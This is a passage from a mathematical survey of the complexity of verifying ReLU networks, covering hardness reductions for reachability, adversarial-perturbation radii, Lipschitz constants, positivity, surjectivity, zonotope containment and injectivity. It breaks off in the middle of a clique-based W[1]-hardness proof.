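One hidden layer is enough for all the gadgets in the repaired network, because negations are affine and can go into the weights of the clause neurons. But the network still has n + 1 outputs for n variables, one for each check b(x_i) and one for y. The number of outputs matters because the reduction needs an input that satisfies n + 1 equations at once, whereas verification, in the sense of f(P) ⊆ Q, fails as soon as f(x) violates a single inequality of Q for some x in P.

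Sälzer and Lange reduced the number of outputs to one with the network

f(x) = Σ_i |x_i − 1/2| − Σ_j max(0, 1 − q_(j1) − q_(j2) − q_(j3)),

where i runs over the variables, j runs over the clauses, and q_(j1), q_(j2) and q_(j3) are the literals of clause j. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so the hidden layer has 2n + m neurons. The inputs must lie in the box [0, 1]^n, and the output must equal n/2. Inside the box the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for every violated clause. So the output reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

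For the example formula, the network has 11 hidden neurons and the target is 2. The satisfying input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 2 and the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1. Setting every input to 1/2, which invalidated the original proof, gives 0.

This construction leaves a gap of at least 1 between the maximum outputs in the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and every clause contains three different variables. Take any point in the box, and let δ_i be the distance of x_i from the nearer of 0 and 1. These distances lower the first sum by Σ δ_i. Rounding every coordinate to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. At the original point, the literals of that clause have values δ_a, δ_b and δ_c, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − δ_a − δ_b − δ_c. Since Σ δ_i includes these three distances, the output is at most n/2 − 1. It is therefore NP-hard to decide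 whether a 2-layer network with one output ever exceeds the threshold n/2 − 1/2 on a box. Shifting the output bias turns this into the positivity problem restricted to a box.

The proof fails without the box. In the example, the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/2) also gives exactly 2, although none of its entries is a truth value. Proofs from 2024 and 2025 do not need the box and still use one output and one hidden layer.

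In a further variant, every ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight. Sälzer and Lange kept the checks b(x_i) but replaced each clause neuron with a plain sum of literals, which the output constraints require to be at least 1. The instance is then a 0-1 integer program written as a network. In the journal version's proof of the same theorem, they added all the checks together and required only that the total be zero, without restricting the inputs. That proof does not work as written because the checks can cancel; for example, b(1/2) = −1/2 and b(3/2) = 1/2. The 2021 proof avoids this problem by giving each check its own output.

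All of these networks use the particular weights and biases −1, 0, 1/2 and 1, which real networks may not contain. Sälzer and Lange therefore showed that reachability stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. The check on each variable becomes

d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx),

which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two numbers serve as true and false. For c = d = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 − |x|, and the truth values are 1 and −1. Each variable also has a second input, which an output constraint forces to be the negative of the first, so that both signs are available.

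Restricting the weights makes the rest of the network larger. The network has six hidden layers, 2n inputs and 2n + 1 outputs, and some of its hidden neurons apply no ReLU. In the general reduction, Sälzer and Lange could remove such neurons using the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

### Approximating the smallest adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes a classifier's decision. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that the size of the smallest such change is hard even to approximate. Given a network f with one output and an input x with f(x) ≤ 0, the problem is to find the smallest L_1-distance from x to an input with a positive output. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n.

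The source problem is Set Cover. Given n elements and d sets of elements, the task is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every element. A greedy algorithm that always takes the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln n of the best solution. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better unless P equals NP.

Weng and colleagues gave the network one input u_j per set, where u_j = 1 means that the set is chosen and u_j = 0 means that it is not. With δ = 1/d, the network computes the following:

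1. For each set, t_j = −max(0, δ − u_j) + max(0, u_j − 1 + δ). This is −δ at u_j = 0, zero between δ and 1 − δ, and δ at u_j = 1.
2. For each element, v_i is the maximum of t_j over all sets that contain the element.
3. The output f(u) is the minimum of all the v_i.

The starting point is u = 0, where the output is −δ. The output is positive only if every element belongs to a set with u_j > 1 − 1/d, so those sets must form a cover. If the smallest cover has k sets, every successful perturbation has an L_1-norm above k(1 − 1/d), and some come arbitrarily close to this bound. So an algorithm that approximates the size of the smallest perturbation within some factor also approximates the size of the smallest cover within the same factor.

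Let the elements be 1, 2 and 3, and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. Choosing only the first set, u = (1, 0, 0), leaves element 3 uncovered and gives the output −1/3. Choosing the first two sets, u = (1, 1, 0), makes every v_i equal to 1/3, so the output is 1/3. Covering all three elements takes at least two sets, and the smallest perturbation has size 2·(2/3) = 4/3.

Setting all inputs to 1 always gives these networks a positive output, so deciding positivity is trivial and only the distance is hard to compute. The result also depends on depth, at least in this construction. A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and longer maxima and minima by repeating this in pairs, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of sets and elements. Weng and colleagues state the factor with n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n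 is the number of elements. If the number of sets is polynomial in n, so is the number of neurons, and the switch only changes the constant in front of the logarithm.

The theorem is about the worst case. On small networks, the paper's fast method certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact value and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Lipschitz constants

A single upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for every input. The L_2-constant, or spectral norm, of an affine layer is easy to compute, and the product of these norms over all layers is an upper bound for the network. This bound can be very loose. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained a ten-layer network with two inputs and obtained a product of about 19,248, while the largest gradient norm on a fine grid of inputs was 17.1.

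They also proved that computing the exact L_2-constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer and no biases. Their network is in effect

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_n·x),

with n inputs and linearly independent weight vectors w₁, …, w_n. On each linear region the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. Because the vectors are linearly independent, the values w_k·x can have any combination of signs, so all 2^n activation patterns occur. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the greatest length of a sum of some of the vectors. If σ_k is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others, the squared length is

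‖σ₁w₁ + … + σ_n w_n‖² = Σ_k Σ_l σ_k σ_l (w_k·w_l).

This is a convex quadratic function of σ. Maximising such functions over the cube [0, 1]^n is known to be NP-hard. A convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so restricting the entries of σ to 0 and 1 does not change the maximum.

The connection is easy to see for Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The network has one input per edge and one hidden neuron per node. For each edge, the neuron for one end has weight 1 on that edge's input and the neuron for the other end has weight −1. When we add the weight vectors of a group of nodes, each edge leaving the group contributes an entry of 1 or −1. Every other edge contributes 0, because its two weights either cancel or are both absent from the sum. The squared length of the sum is therefore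 the number of edges between the group and the remaining nodes.

These weight vectors add up to zero, so they are not linearly independent, and some activation patterns may not occur. If the graph is connected, only the patterns with all neurons active or all inactive can be missing, and both have gradient zero. The L_2-Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly the square root of the largest cut. For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the constant is √2.

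Scaman and Virmaux's result left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, showed that approximation is hard for two other norms. They considered the local constant, which compares only pairs of inputs from a given open set. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the local L_1- or L_∞-constant of a network with one output within a factor of N^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. Here N is the size of the network's description, which is at least proportional to the number of inputs and neurons. For N = 1,000,000 and c = 0.1, the factor is about 250,000.

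The result comes from the hardness of approximating the largest independent set in a graph. A single node is always an independent set, and the largest independent set is bigger by at most a factor equal to the number of nodes. Under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a much better approximation. Jordan and Dimakis then used a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers, for exact computation. Solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, but a user can stop early and still get a valid upper bound.

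### The number of inputs

The table lists what the constructions for reachability, perturbations and the L_2-constant require. Its first row describes the repaired network with the negations merged into the clause neurons.

| Result | Source problem | Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs | Restriction on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, with the repair by Sälzer and Lange | 3-SAT with n variables | n | 1 | n + 1 | none |
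| Sälzer and Lange, one output | 3-SAT with n variables | n | 1 | 1 | box [0, 1]^n |
| Sälzer and Lange, weights −c, 0, d | 3-SAT with n variables | 2n | 6 | 2n + 1 | none |
| Weng and colleagues | Set Cover with d sets | d | grows logarithmically | 1 | L_1-distance from a given input |
| Scaman and Virmaux | quadratic maximisation with n variables | n | 1 | 1 | none |

In every row, the number of inputs grows with the source instance. Any NP-hardness proof for a fixed number of layers needs this growth unless P equals NP, because enumeration takes polynomial time when the number of layers and the number of inputs are both fixed.

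The early proofs thus give little information about networks with few inputs. Scaman and Virmaux found that a simple grid search estimates the Lipschitz constant efficiently for up to about five inputs. But Weng and colleagues noted that Reluplex can take a few hours to verify a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons around a single data point. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange listed dimensionality among the parameters whose effect on the complexity of reachability still needed study.

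Their one-output reduction does imply a lower bound in the input dimension d. It turns n variables into n inputs, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm can decide in 2^o(d)·poly(N) time whether a 2-layer network exceeds a threshold on a box. The bound does not rule out a running time of 2^d·poly(N), which would make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Enumeration takes about m^d steps for a hidden layer of m neurons.

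## 2024 to mid-2025: one hidden layer is already hard

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that positivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, when every real vector is a permitted input. Positivity is therefore hard even without the box that Sälzer and Lange's one-output network needs to hold its inputs at 0 or 1. Surjectivity is NP-complete as well. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2025 under the title *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*.

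### Surjectivity without biases

A network f is surjective exactly when its bias-free version f₀ takes both positive and negative values. The proof uses the fact that f(x) and f₀(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

The two networks can be compared layer by layer on the same input. A preactivation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus, in f only, a bias. If those values differ by at most c in every coordinate, the preactivations differ by at most c times the sum of the absolute weights, plus the absolute value of the bias. Taking the maximum with zero never increases a difference. Since the inputs are equal, c starts at 0, and repeating this step through the last layer gives a bound C on the difference between the outputs that depends only on the weights and biases. The tent function has hidden biases 0, −1 and −2 and output weights 1, −2 and 1, so C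 = 0 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, although the actual difference is never more than 1.

If f is surjective, it takes a value above C and a value below −C, and f₀ is positive at the first input and negative at the second. Conversely, if f₀ takes both signs, scaling up the corresponding inputs makes f unbounded in both directions, so by continuity it takes every real value.

Two inputs on which f₀ has opposite signs therefore certify surjectivity, which puts the problem in NP for any number of layers. With one hidden layer, the candidate inputs can be listed. The hyperplanes of a bias-free network all pass through the origin and cut the input space into cones, and f₀ is linear on each cone. If the weight vectors span the input space, every point of a cone is a nonnegative combination of points on the cone's edges, so if f₀ is positive somewhere in the cone, it is positive on an edge. Each edge lies on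 d − 1 independent hyperplanes, so n hidden neurons produce at most 2n^(d−1) edges.

### One positivity question instead of two

Deciding surjectivity means deciding positivity for both f₀ and −f₀. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can quickly find an input where f₀ is non-zero, if one exists. That input shows that either f₀ or −f₀ is positive somewhere, so the algorithm only has to check the other.

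To see how, use max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2 to rewrite the network as

f₀(x) = a·x + Σ_k κ_k·|u_k·x|,

after merging neurons with parallel weight vectors, so that no two of the u_k are parallel. If every κ_k is zero, f₀ is linear and the vector a shows whether it is zero everywhere. Otherwise, choose some k with κ_k ≠ 0 and a point x on the hyperplane u_k·x = 0 that lies on none of the other hyperplanes. For small ε > 0, all the other terms are linear between x − εu_k and x + εu_k, so they cancel in

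f₀(x + εu_k) + f₀(x − εu_k) − 2·f₀(x) = 2κ_k·ε·‖u_k‖²,

where ‖u_k‖ is the Euclidean length. The right-hand side is not zero, so f₀ is non-zero at one of the three points. Froese and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the gradients on the two sides of the hyperplane.

Call the point x*. If f₀(x*) is negative, f is surjective exactly when f₀ is positive somewhere. If f₀(x*) is positive, f is surjective exactly when −f₀ is positive somewhere. The translation also works in the other direction. A program that decides surjectivity can decide positivity for a bias-free network by first looking for x*. If f₀(x*) is positive, the answer is yes, and if f₀ is zero everywhere, the answer is no. Otherwise f₀(x*) is negative, and f₀ is positive somewhere exactly when it is surjective.

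This shortcut requires a single hidden layer. With two hidden layers and biases, recognising the zero function is NP-hard, because the formula network of Stargalla and colleagues is zero everywhere exactly when its formula is unsatisfiable.

### The reduction from Positive Cut

The hardness proof can use only the sign of a bias-free network's output, because scaling the input can make any positive output arbitrarily large. A target such as "a cut with at least 50 edges" therefore cannot be encoded directly, and the reduction must start from a problem whose threshold is zero.

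Froese and colleagues used Positive Cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose edges have positive or negative integer weights has a cut with total weight above zero. A cut consists of the edges between a set of nodes and the remaining nodes.

Positive Cut is NP-hard because it can express Densest Cut, which Bonsma and colleagues had proved NP-hard in 2010. In Densest Cut the task is to find a split where the number of cut edges, divided by the number of node pairs on opposite sides, exceeds a fraction a/b. Give every edge of the graph the weight b − a and every non-adjacent pair the weight −a. If a split separates p pairs, of which e are edges, its weight is

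(b − a)·e − a·(p − e) = b·e − a·p,

which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b. In a path 1–2–3 with the threshold 3/4, both edges get the weight 1 and the missing pair gets −3. Separating node 2 from the others cuts two edges out of two pairs and has weight 2. Separating node 1 cuts one edge out of two pairs and has weight −2.

The network has one input per node and computes

φ(x) = Σ w_ij·|x_i − x_j|,

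where the sum runs over the edges and each absolute value takes two hidden neurons. If some set S gives a positive cut, set x_i = 1 for the nodes in S and x_i = 0 for the others. Then |x_i − x_j| is 1 for the cut edges and 0 for all other edges, so φ(x) is the weight of the cut.

For the other direction, a positive output at any real input has to imply a positive cut. The earlier reductions needed extra gadgets to exclude fractional inputs, but here every real input is a combination of cuts. Sort the coordinates of x into v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_n, and let S_k contain the nodes with the k smallest values. The distance |x_i − x_j| is the sum of the gaps between the two values, and the gap from v_k to v_(k+1) counts exactly when S_k separates i from j. Therefore

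φ(x) = Σ_k (v_(k+1) − v_k)·w(S_k),

where w(S_k) is the weight of the cut. The gaps are never negative, so φ(x) > 0 is possible only if some w(S_k) is positive.

For a triangle with w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = −3 and w₁₃ = −1, the output at e₁ = (1, 0, 0) is 2 − 1 = 1, the weight of the cut that separates node 1. The cuts that separate nodes 2 and 3 have weights −1 and −4, so φ takes both signs and is surjective. At (5, 1, 3) the sorted values are 1, 3 and 5, and both gaps equal 2. The first gap separates node 2 and contributes 2·(−1), and the second separates node 1 and contributes 2·1, so the output is 0. Direct calculation also gives 2·4 − 3·2 − 1·2 = 0.

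Now change w₁₃ to −2. By the triangle inequality, |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |x₁ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₂|, so

φ(x) ≤ 2|x₁ − x₃| + 2|x₃ − x₂| − 3|x₂ − x₃| − 2|x₁ − x₃| = −|x₂ − x₃| ≤ 0.

No input gives a positive output, so the network is no longer surjective. One inequality proves this for a triangle, but unless NP equals coNP, some large graphs have no short proof of this kind.

### Small balls and other input sets

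Engineers rarely verify a network on the whole input space. Checking robustness, for example, means checking a small ball around a given input. Froese and colleagues showed that shrinking the input set does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Let S be a set that contains a ball of radius ε around a point z, let t be any threshold, and let f be a bias-free network. Define

g(x) = f(x − z) + t.

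This changes only the biases. If f(y) > 0 for some y, then f stays positive as y is scaled down, and once y is short enough, z + y lies in the ball, so g exceeds t somewhere in S. Conversely, if g(x) > t for some x, then f(x − z) > 0. So g ≤ t on S exactly when f is never positive, and verifying this bound is coNP-hard.

The argument applies to boxes, balls in any norm and the whole space. It also applies to input sets that lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, such as images in which only some pixels may vary, as long as the number of free directions can grow. For these sets, the network projects its input onto the subspace before applying f.

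The value at the centre, g(z), is t, so a classifier with this threshold would have no margin at z. We can add one for the Positive Cut network. Its weights are integers, so a positive cut has weight at least 1, and the corresponding 0/1 vector, scaled by ε, lies in the L_∞-ball of radius ε and gives an output of at least ε. Lowering the output bias by ε/2 puts the centre ε/2 below the threshold. The maximum on the ball is then t − ε/2 if no positive cut exists and at least t + ε/2 if one does.

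Shrinking the ball never makes the problem easier, because all of the network's hyperplanes pass through z. In a trained network, however, a typical data point usually lies inside a linear region, so a small enough ball around it stays in that region, where the output is a single affine function.

Froese and colleagues also ruled out approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm returned a number a with a ≤ max f ≤ C·a, where the maximum is over a set S with z = 0. If f is never positive, the maximum is f(0) = 0, so a cannot be positive. If f is positive somewhere, the maximum is positive and so is a. The sign of a would therefore decide positivity. This argument does not rule out approximations with a fixed absolute error on suitably scaled networks.

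### Zonotopes

For one hidden layer, positivity has an exact translation into geometry. The zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_m is the set of all points λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m with every λ_i between 0 and 1. The support function of a bounded closed convex set P is

h_P(x) = the maximum of x·y over all y in P,

which measures how far P extends in the direction x. For the segment from 0 to w, the maximum is at one of the two ends, so the support function is max(0, w·x), a single ReLU neuron. When we add segments, each point of the sum consists of independently chosen points on the segments, so the support functions add up too. A sum of ReLU neurons without biases is therefore the support function of the zonotope generated by their weight vectors.

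In a general bias-free network with one hidden layer, we can multiply each weight vector by the absolute value of the neuron's output weight, which leaves only the output weights 1 and −1. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope generated by the neurons with output weight 1, and Z⁻ the one generated by the neurons with output weight −1. Then

f(x) = h_(Z⁺)(x) − h_(Z⁻)(x),

and f takes a positive value exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it extends no further in any direction, so f(x) ≤ 0 for all x. If some point p of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates p from Z⁻. Its normal vector x, pointing towards p, satisfies x·p > h_(Z⁻)(x). Since h_(Z⁺)(x) is at least x·p, f(x) is positive. (The proof by Froese and colleagues uses one vector both as the point p and as the direction x, which are different in general, but the result is correct.)

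For example, let Z⁻ be the unit square, with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Z⁺ have the generators (1, 1/2) and (0, 1/2). The corners of Z⁺ are (0, 0), (1, 1/2), (0, 1/2) and (1, 1), all in the square, so the network never gives a positive output. If the second generator is (0, 3/4) instead, each generator is still in the square but their sum, (1, 5/4), is not. The network is now

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂/2) + max(0, 3x₂/4) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂),

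and in the upward direction (0, 1) it gives 1/2 + 3/4 − 0 − 1 = 1/4. Checking the generators one at a time would have missed this. In general, m generators have 2^m sums, and any of them may be the one that sticks out.

In the triangle example, Z⁺ is the segment between −2(e₁ − e₂) and 2(e₁ − e₂). With w₁₃ = −2, Z⁻ consists of the points α(e₁ − e₃) + β(e₃ − e₂) with |α| ≤ 2 and |β| ≤ 3. The endpoint 2(e₁ − e₂) equals 2(e₁ − e₃) + 2(e₃ − e₂), so it lies in Z⁻. Since Z⁻ is symmetric about the origin and convex, it contains the whole segment. This is like sending two units from node 1 to node 2 through node 3, along connections with capacities 2 and 3. With w₁₃ = −1, the first capacity drops to 1, which is too small for two units, so the endpoint lies outside Z⁻.

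### The containment problem in control engineering

Control engineers use zonotopes to describe the states a system can reach. If the reachable set after the next time step lies inside the current one, the system can never leave the current set. Kulmburg and Althoff proved in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (2021) that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that the NP-hardness of positivity follows from this result through the duality, but they consider their own reduction more direct.

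Kulmburg and Althoff started from the fact that it is easy to check whether a zonotope contains a single point. For a zonotope centred at the origin, with coefficients between −1 and 1, a linear program finds the coefficients that produce the point and have the smallest maximum absolute value. The point is in the zonotope if this value is at most 1. If the zonotope has full dimension, this value defines a norm, so checking whether Z₁ lies in Z₂ means maximising the norm defined by Z₂ over Z₁. Norms are convex, so the maximum occurs at a corner of Z₁, of which there may be exponentially many.

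Their hardness proof begins with a parallelotope, the set of points x in n dimensions with |v_i·x| ≤ 1 for n linearly independent vectors v_i. Finding the largest L_1-norm in such a set is NP-hard. By polar duality, this number is the reciprocal of r, where [−r, r]^n is the largest cube that fits inside the polytope with corners ±v₁, …, ±v_n. That polytope is not a zonotope in general, so Kulmburg and Althoff added a dimension, raised all 2n corners to a small height α, and used the raised vectors as the generators of a zonotope. A point of this zonotope at height α has coefficients that add up to 1, so the slice at that height is the original polytope. For small enough α, the largest cube that fits inside the zonotope and shares its centre determines r. Containment is therefore hard even if the inner zonotope is a cube.

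They also gave exact algorithms for special cases. If Z₁ has m₁ generators, it has at most 2^(m₁) corners, and solving one linear program per corner decides containment. Here m₁ is the number of neurons with a positive output weight. A network with ten such neurons and a thousand with negative output weights therefore needs at most 1,024 linear programs, whereas trying all activation patterns would be infeasible.

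If the dimension d is fixed, an algorithm can go through the facets of Z₂ instead. With m₂ generators there are at most 2·C(m₂, d − 1) facets, which for fixed d is a polynomial in m₂ of degree d − 1. In experiments where both zonotopes had 2d generators, this method ran out of memory above dimension 10. For large instances, Kulmburg and Althoff recommended running two faster methods in parallel: an existing approximate test, which was better at confirming containment, and a numerical search for a point of Z₁ outside Z₂, which was better at refuting it.

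### Injectivity: hard in general, tractable with few inputs

Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is hard in general but much easier when the input dimension is small. Injectivity matters for generative models and inverse problems, where a user needs to recover the input from the output.

Puthawala and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every cell, the weight vectors of the active neurons have rank d. Inactive neurons output zero throughout a cell, so only the active ones can distinguish inputs within it. If their weight vectors have a lower rank, the input can move a little in some direction without changing any output. With one input, the neuron max(0, x) is not injective, but the pair max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is. Testing all the cells takes about m^d steps for m neurons.

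Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete. Their reduction turns a directed graph with n nodes into a layer with one neuron max(0, x_i − x_j) for every arc from i to j, where x_n is fixed at 0. The output gives the difference x_i − x_j for each arc whose neuron is active. If these active arcs connect all the nodes, ignoring direction, the differences and x_n = 0 determine the whole input. If they don't, the inputs for all nodes not connected to node n can shift by the same small amount without changing the output.

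The inactive arcs all lead from smaller to larger values, so they cannot form a directed cycle. Conversely, any set of arcs with no directed cycle is inactive under some ordering of the inputs. The layer is therefore not injective exactly when removing some such set disconnects the graph. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding this is NP-hard by a reduction from the problem of colouring points with two colours so that no listed triple has only one colour. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides injectivity in 2^o(m+d) time.

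Even so, they found an algorithm that takes (d + 1)^d·poly(N) time. It searches for a point where the active neurons have rank below d, counting a neuron as active if its weighted sum plus bias is exactly zero. Each branch of the search keeps a set A of neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, which it assumes to be active, and the polyhedron P of inputs for which this is true. It then proceeds as follows:

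1. If A contains d neurons, abandon the branch.
2. Set aside all neurons whose weight vectors are combinations of those in A, since they cannot raise the rank.
3. Use a linear program to look for a point of P at which all the remaining neurons are inactive. At such a point the rank is at most the size of A, which is below d, so the layer is not injective and the search ends.
4. If there is no such point, at least one remaining neuron is active at every point of P. Find d + 1 neurons for which this is still true, and start a new branch for each, adding that neuron to A.

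The last step uses Helly's theorem (1923). If finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of the sets have no point in common. Here each set is the part of P on which one of the remaining neurons is inactive. Linear programming duality gives a way to find these neurons in polynomial time.

Each branching adds one to the rank, so the search is at most d levels deep, with at most d + 1 branches at each step. For d = 4 inputs and m = 1,000 neurons, (d + 1)^d is 625, while m^d is 10^12. Froese and colleagues left open whether the factor (d + 1)^d can be improved.

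The same search does not decide positivity. A point that disproves injectivity has fewer than d independent active weight vectors, so a few correct guesses are enough to find it. A network's output, however, depends on the sum over all active neurons. A positive output may require hundreds of them, and guessing one more makes no progress in any measure bounded by d.

A deeper network is injective if all its layers are, but the converse fails because a later layer only needs to be injective on the values that earlier layers can produce. The 2024 paper left the parameterised complexity of deciding injectivity for deeper networks open. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, fixed-parameter tractability does not extend to these networks.

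### The open problem of 2025

By mid-2025, positivity and injectivity were both known to be hard in general and solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs d. But only injectivity had a known algorithm whose running time did not have d in the exponent of the network size. The Positive Cut reduction could not explain this difference because it uses as many inputs as the graph has nodes.

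In *Open Problem*, presented to the COLT conference that summer, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether two problems are fixed-parameter tractable in d. The first is deciding positivity, or equivalently zonotope non-containment. The second is norm maximisation over zonotopes, which means finding the largest L_p-norm of any point in a zonotope with given generators. This corresponds to computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer.

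*Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) had already classified the complexity of norm maximisation over general polytopes described by linear inequalities, for whole-number values of p. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for p = 1. The L_1-norm of y is the largest value of σ·y over the 2^d vectors σ with entries 1 and −1, so solving 2^d linear programs is enough. For every larger whole number p, the problem is W[1]-hard. Zonotopes are a special class of polytopes, so the problem could still be easier for them.

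For positivity and containment, a proof from September 2025 showed that the answer to the COLT question is no, unless FPT equals W[1].

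## September 2025: few inputs do not make positivity and surjectivity easy

In a September 2025 preprint, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, Froese and colleagues answered the COLT question about positivity by proving that positivity of a 2-layer network is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. Positivity therefore has no algorithm like the one for injectivity unless FPT equals W[1]. The proof translates the search for a clique of size k into a positivity question about a network with k + 1 inputs. Surjectivity and zonotope non-containment are just as hard.

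### Keeping the number of inputs linear in the clique size

The reductions from 3-SAT and Positive Cut give every variable or node its own input. A graph with 1,000 nodes would then need 1,000 inputs, even for a clique size of 10. In a parameterised reduction, the number of inputs may depend on the clique size but not on the size of the graph, so a single input has to select one node out of many. A real number can do that if every node has a numerical label.

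To prove W[1]-hardness alone, the number of inputs could be any function of k. For example, each pair of positions in the clique could have its own input, which selects an edge, and the network could check that the selected edges fit together. With k = 10 this would take 45 inputs. But the number of inputs, k(k − 1)/2, grows quadratically, so under the ETH this reduction would rule out only a running time of N^o(√d) instead of N^o(d). Froese and colleagues therefore let each input select a node, and the network must compute from the labels whether two selected nodes are adjacent.

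The reduction is from Multicoloured Clique, which asks whether a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours contains a clique with exactly one node of each colour. This problem is as hard as Clique. To translate a Clique instance, we make k copies of the node set, one in each colour, and join a copy of u to a copy of v in a different colour whenever u and v are adjacent. No node is adjacent to itself, so a coloured clique in the new graph comes from k different nodes. Multicoloured Clique is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to k, and under the ETH no algorithm solves it in ρ(k)·|V|^o(k) time for any computable function ρ, where |V| is the number of nodes. The colours are useful because each colour can have its own input.

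### Labels whose sums identify an edge

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ select a red and a green node. Ideally, a gadget would output a positive value near the points (x₁, x₂) that correspond to edges and zero everywhere else. One hidden layer cannot do this, because each neuron bends the function equally strongly along an entire line in the plane. It can, however, produce a stripe, where the output depends only on a weighted sum of the two inputs. Froese and colleagues use the plain sum x₁ + x₂.

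The sum must then identify both nodes. Consecutive labels do not work. If the red nodes have labels 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, then 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, and the network cannot distinguish an edge between 1 and 4 from an edge between 2 and 3. The labels need to form a Sidon set, a set of positive integers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. (A pair may consist of the same number twice.)

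In 1944, Mian and Chowla introduced a greedy procedure that starts with 1 and repeatedly adds the smallest number that keeps all the sums different. It skips 3 because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, and 5 because 1 + 5 = 2 + 4. The first six numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21.

The m-th of these labels is at most m³. A number is ruled out only if it equals a + b − c for earlier labels a, b and c, or lies halfway between two earlier labels, and fewer than m³ numbers meet either condition. With 1,000 nodes, the greedy labels are therefore at most a billion and fit into 30 binary digits. Powers of two also form a Sidon set, but the largest would have 1,000 binary digits.

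### Node spikes and edge spikes

Write ω_v for the label of node v. For each node v of colour c, three hidden neurons compute a node spike,

max(0, 8(x_c − ω_v + 1/8)) − max(0, 16(x_c − ω_v)) + max(0, 8(x_c − ω_v − 1/8)).

This is the tent function t from the earlier examples, made eight times narrower and moved so that its peak is at the label. It is positive only where x_c is within 1/8 of ω_v.

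For each edge between a node u of colour r and a node v of colour l, three more neurons compute an edge spike. With s = x_r + x_l and ω = ω_u + ω_v, it is

max(0, 4(s − ω + 1/4)) − max(0, 8(s − ω)) + max(0, 4(s − ω − 1/4)).

This function is zero except on the stripe in the (x_r, x_l)-plane where s is within 1/4 of ω. It equals 1 along the middle of the stripe.

The proof in Froese and colleagues also describes the edge spike piece by piece, apparently with a sign error. It gives the rising side as 4(s − ω − 1/4), which runs from −2 to −1 instead of from 0 to 1. Replacing −1/4 with +1/4 fixes it. The three-neuron formula is correct, so the error does not affect the result.

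Now add up the spikes. Let p_c(x_c) be the sum of the node spikes for colour c, and let s_rl(x_r, x_l) be the sum of the edge spikes for the colours r and l. The network computes

f(x) = p₁(x₁) + … + p_k(x_k) + Σ s_rl(x_r, x_l),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of colours. The labels are different integers, so the node spikes for one colour never overlap, and p_c always lies between 0 and 1. The edge spikes for one pair of colours do not overlap either, because the sums of their labels are different integers. So f is a sum of k + C(k, 2) terms, each between 0 and 1. Call this number of terms T. The network has k inputs and one hidden layer with 3(|V| + |E|) neurons, where |E| is the number of edges.

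### Only a clique reaches the maximum

If the graph has a coloured clique, setting each colour's input to the label of the clique's node in that colour makes every node term 1. Every edge term is also 1, because every two clique nodes are joined by an edge whose spike peaks at the sum of their labels. The output is therefore T, the largest possible value.

For the converse, suppose that f(x) > T − 1 for some real input x. No term can be zero, because the other T − 1 terms add up to at most T − 1. The proof then has three steps:

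1. Since p_c(x_c) is positive, x_c lies within 1/8 of the label of exactly one node of colour c. Call this node v_c.
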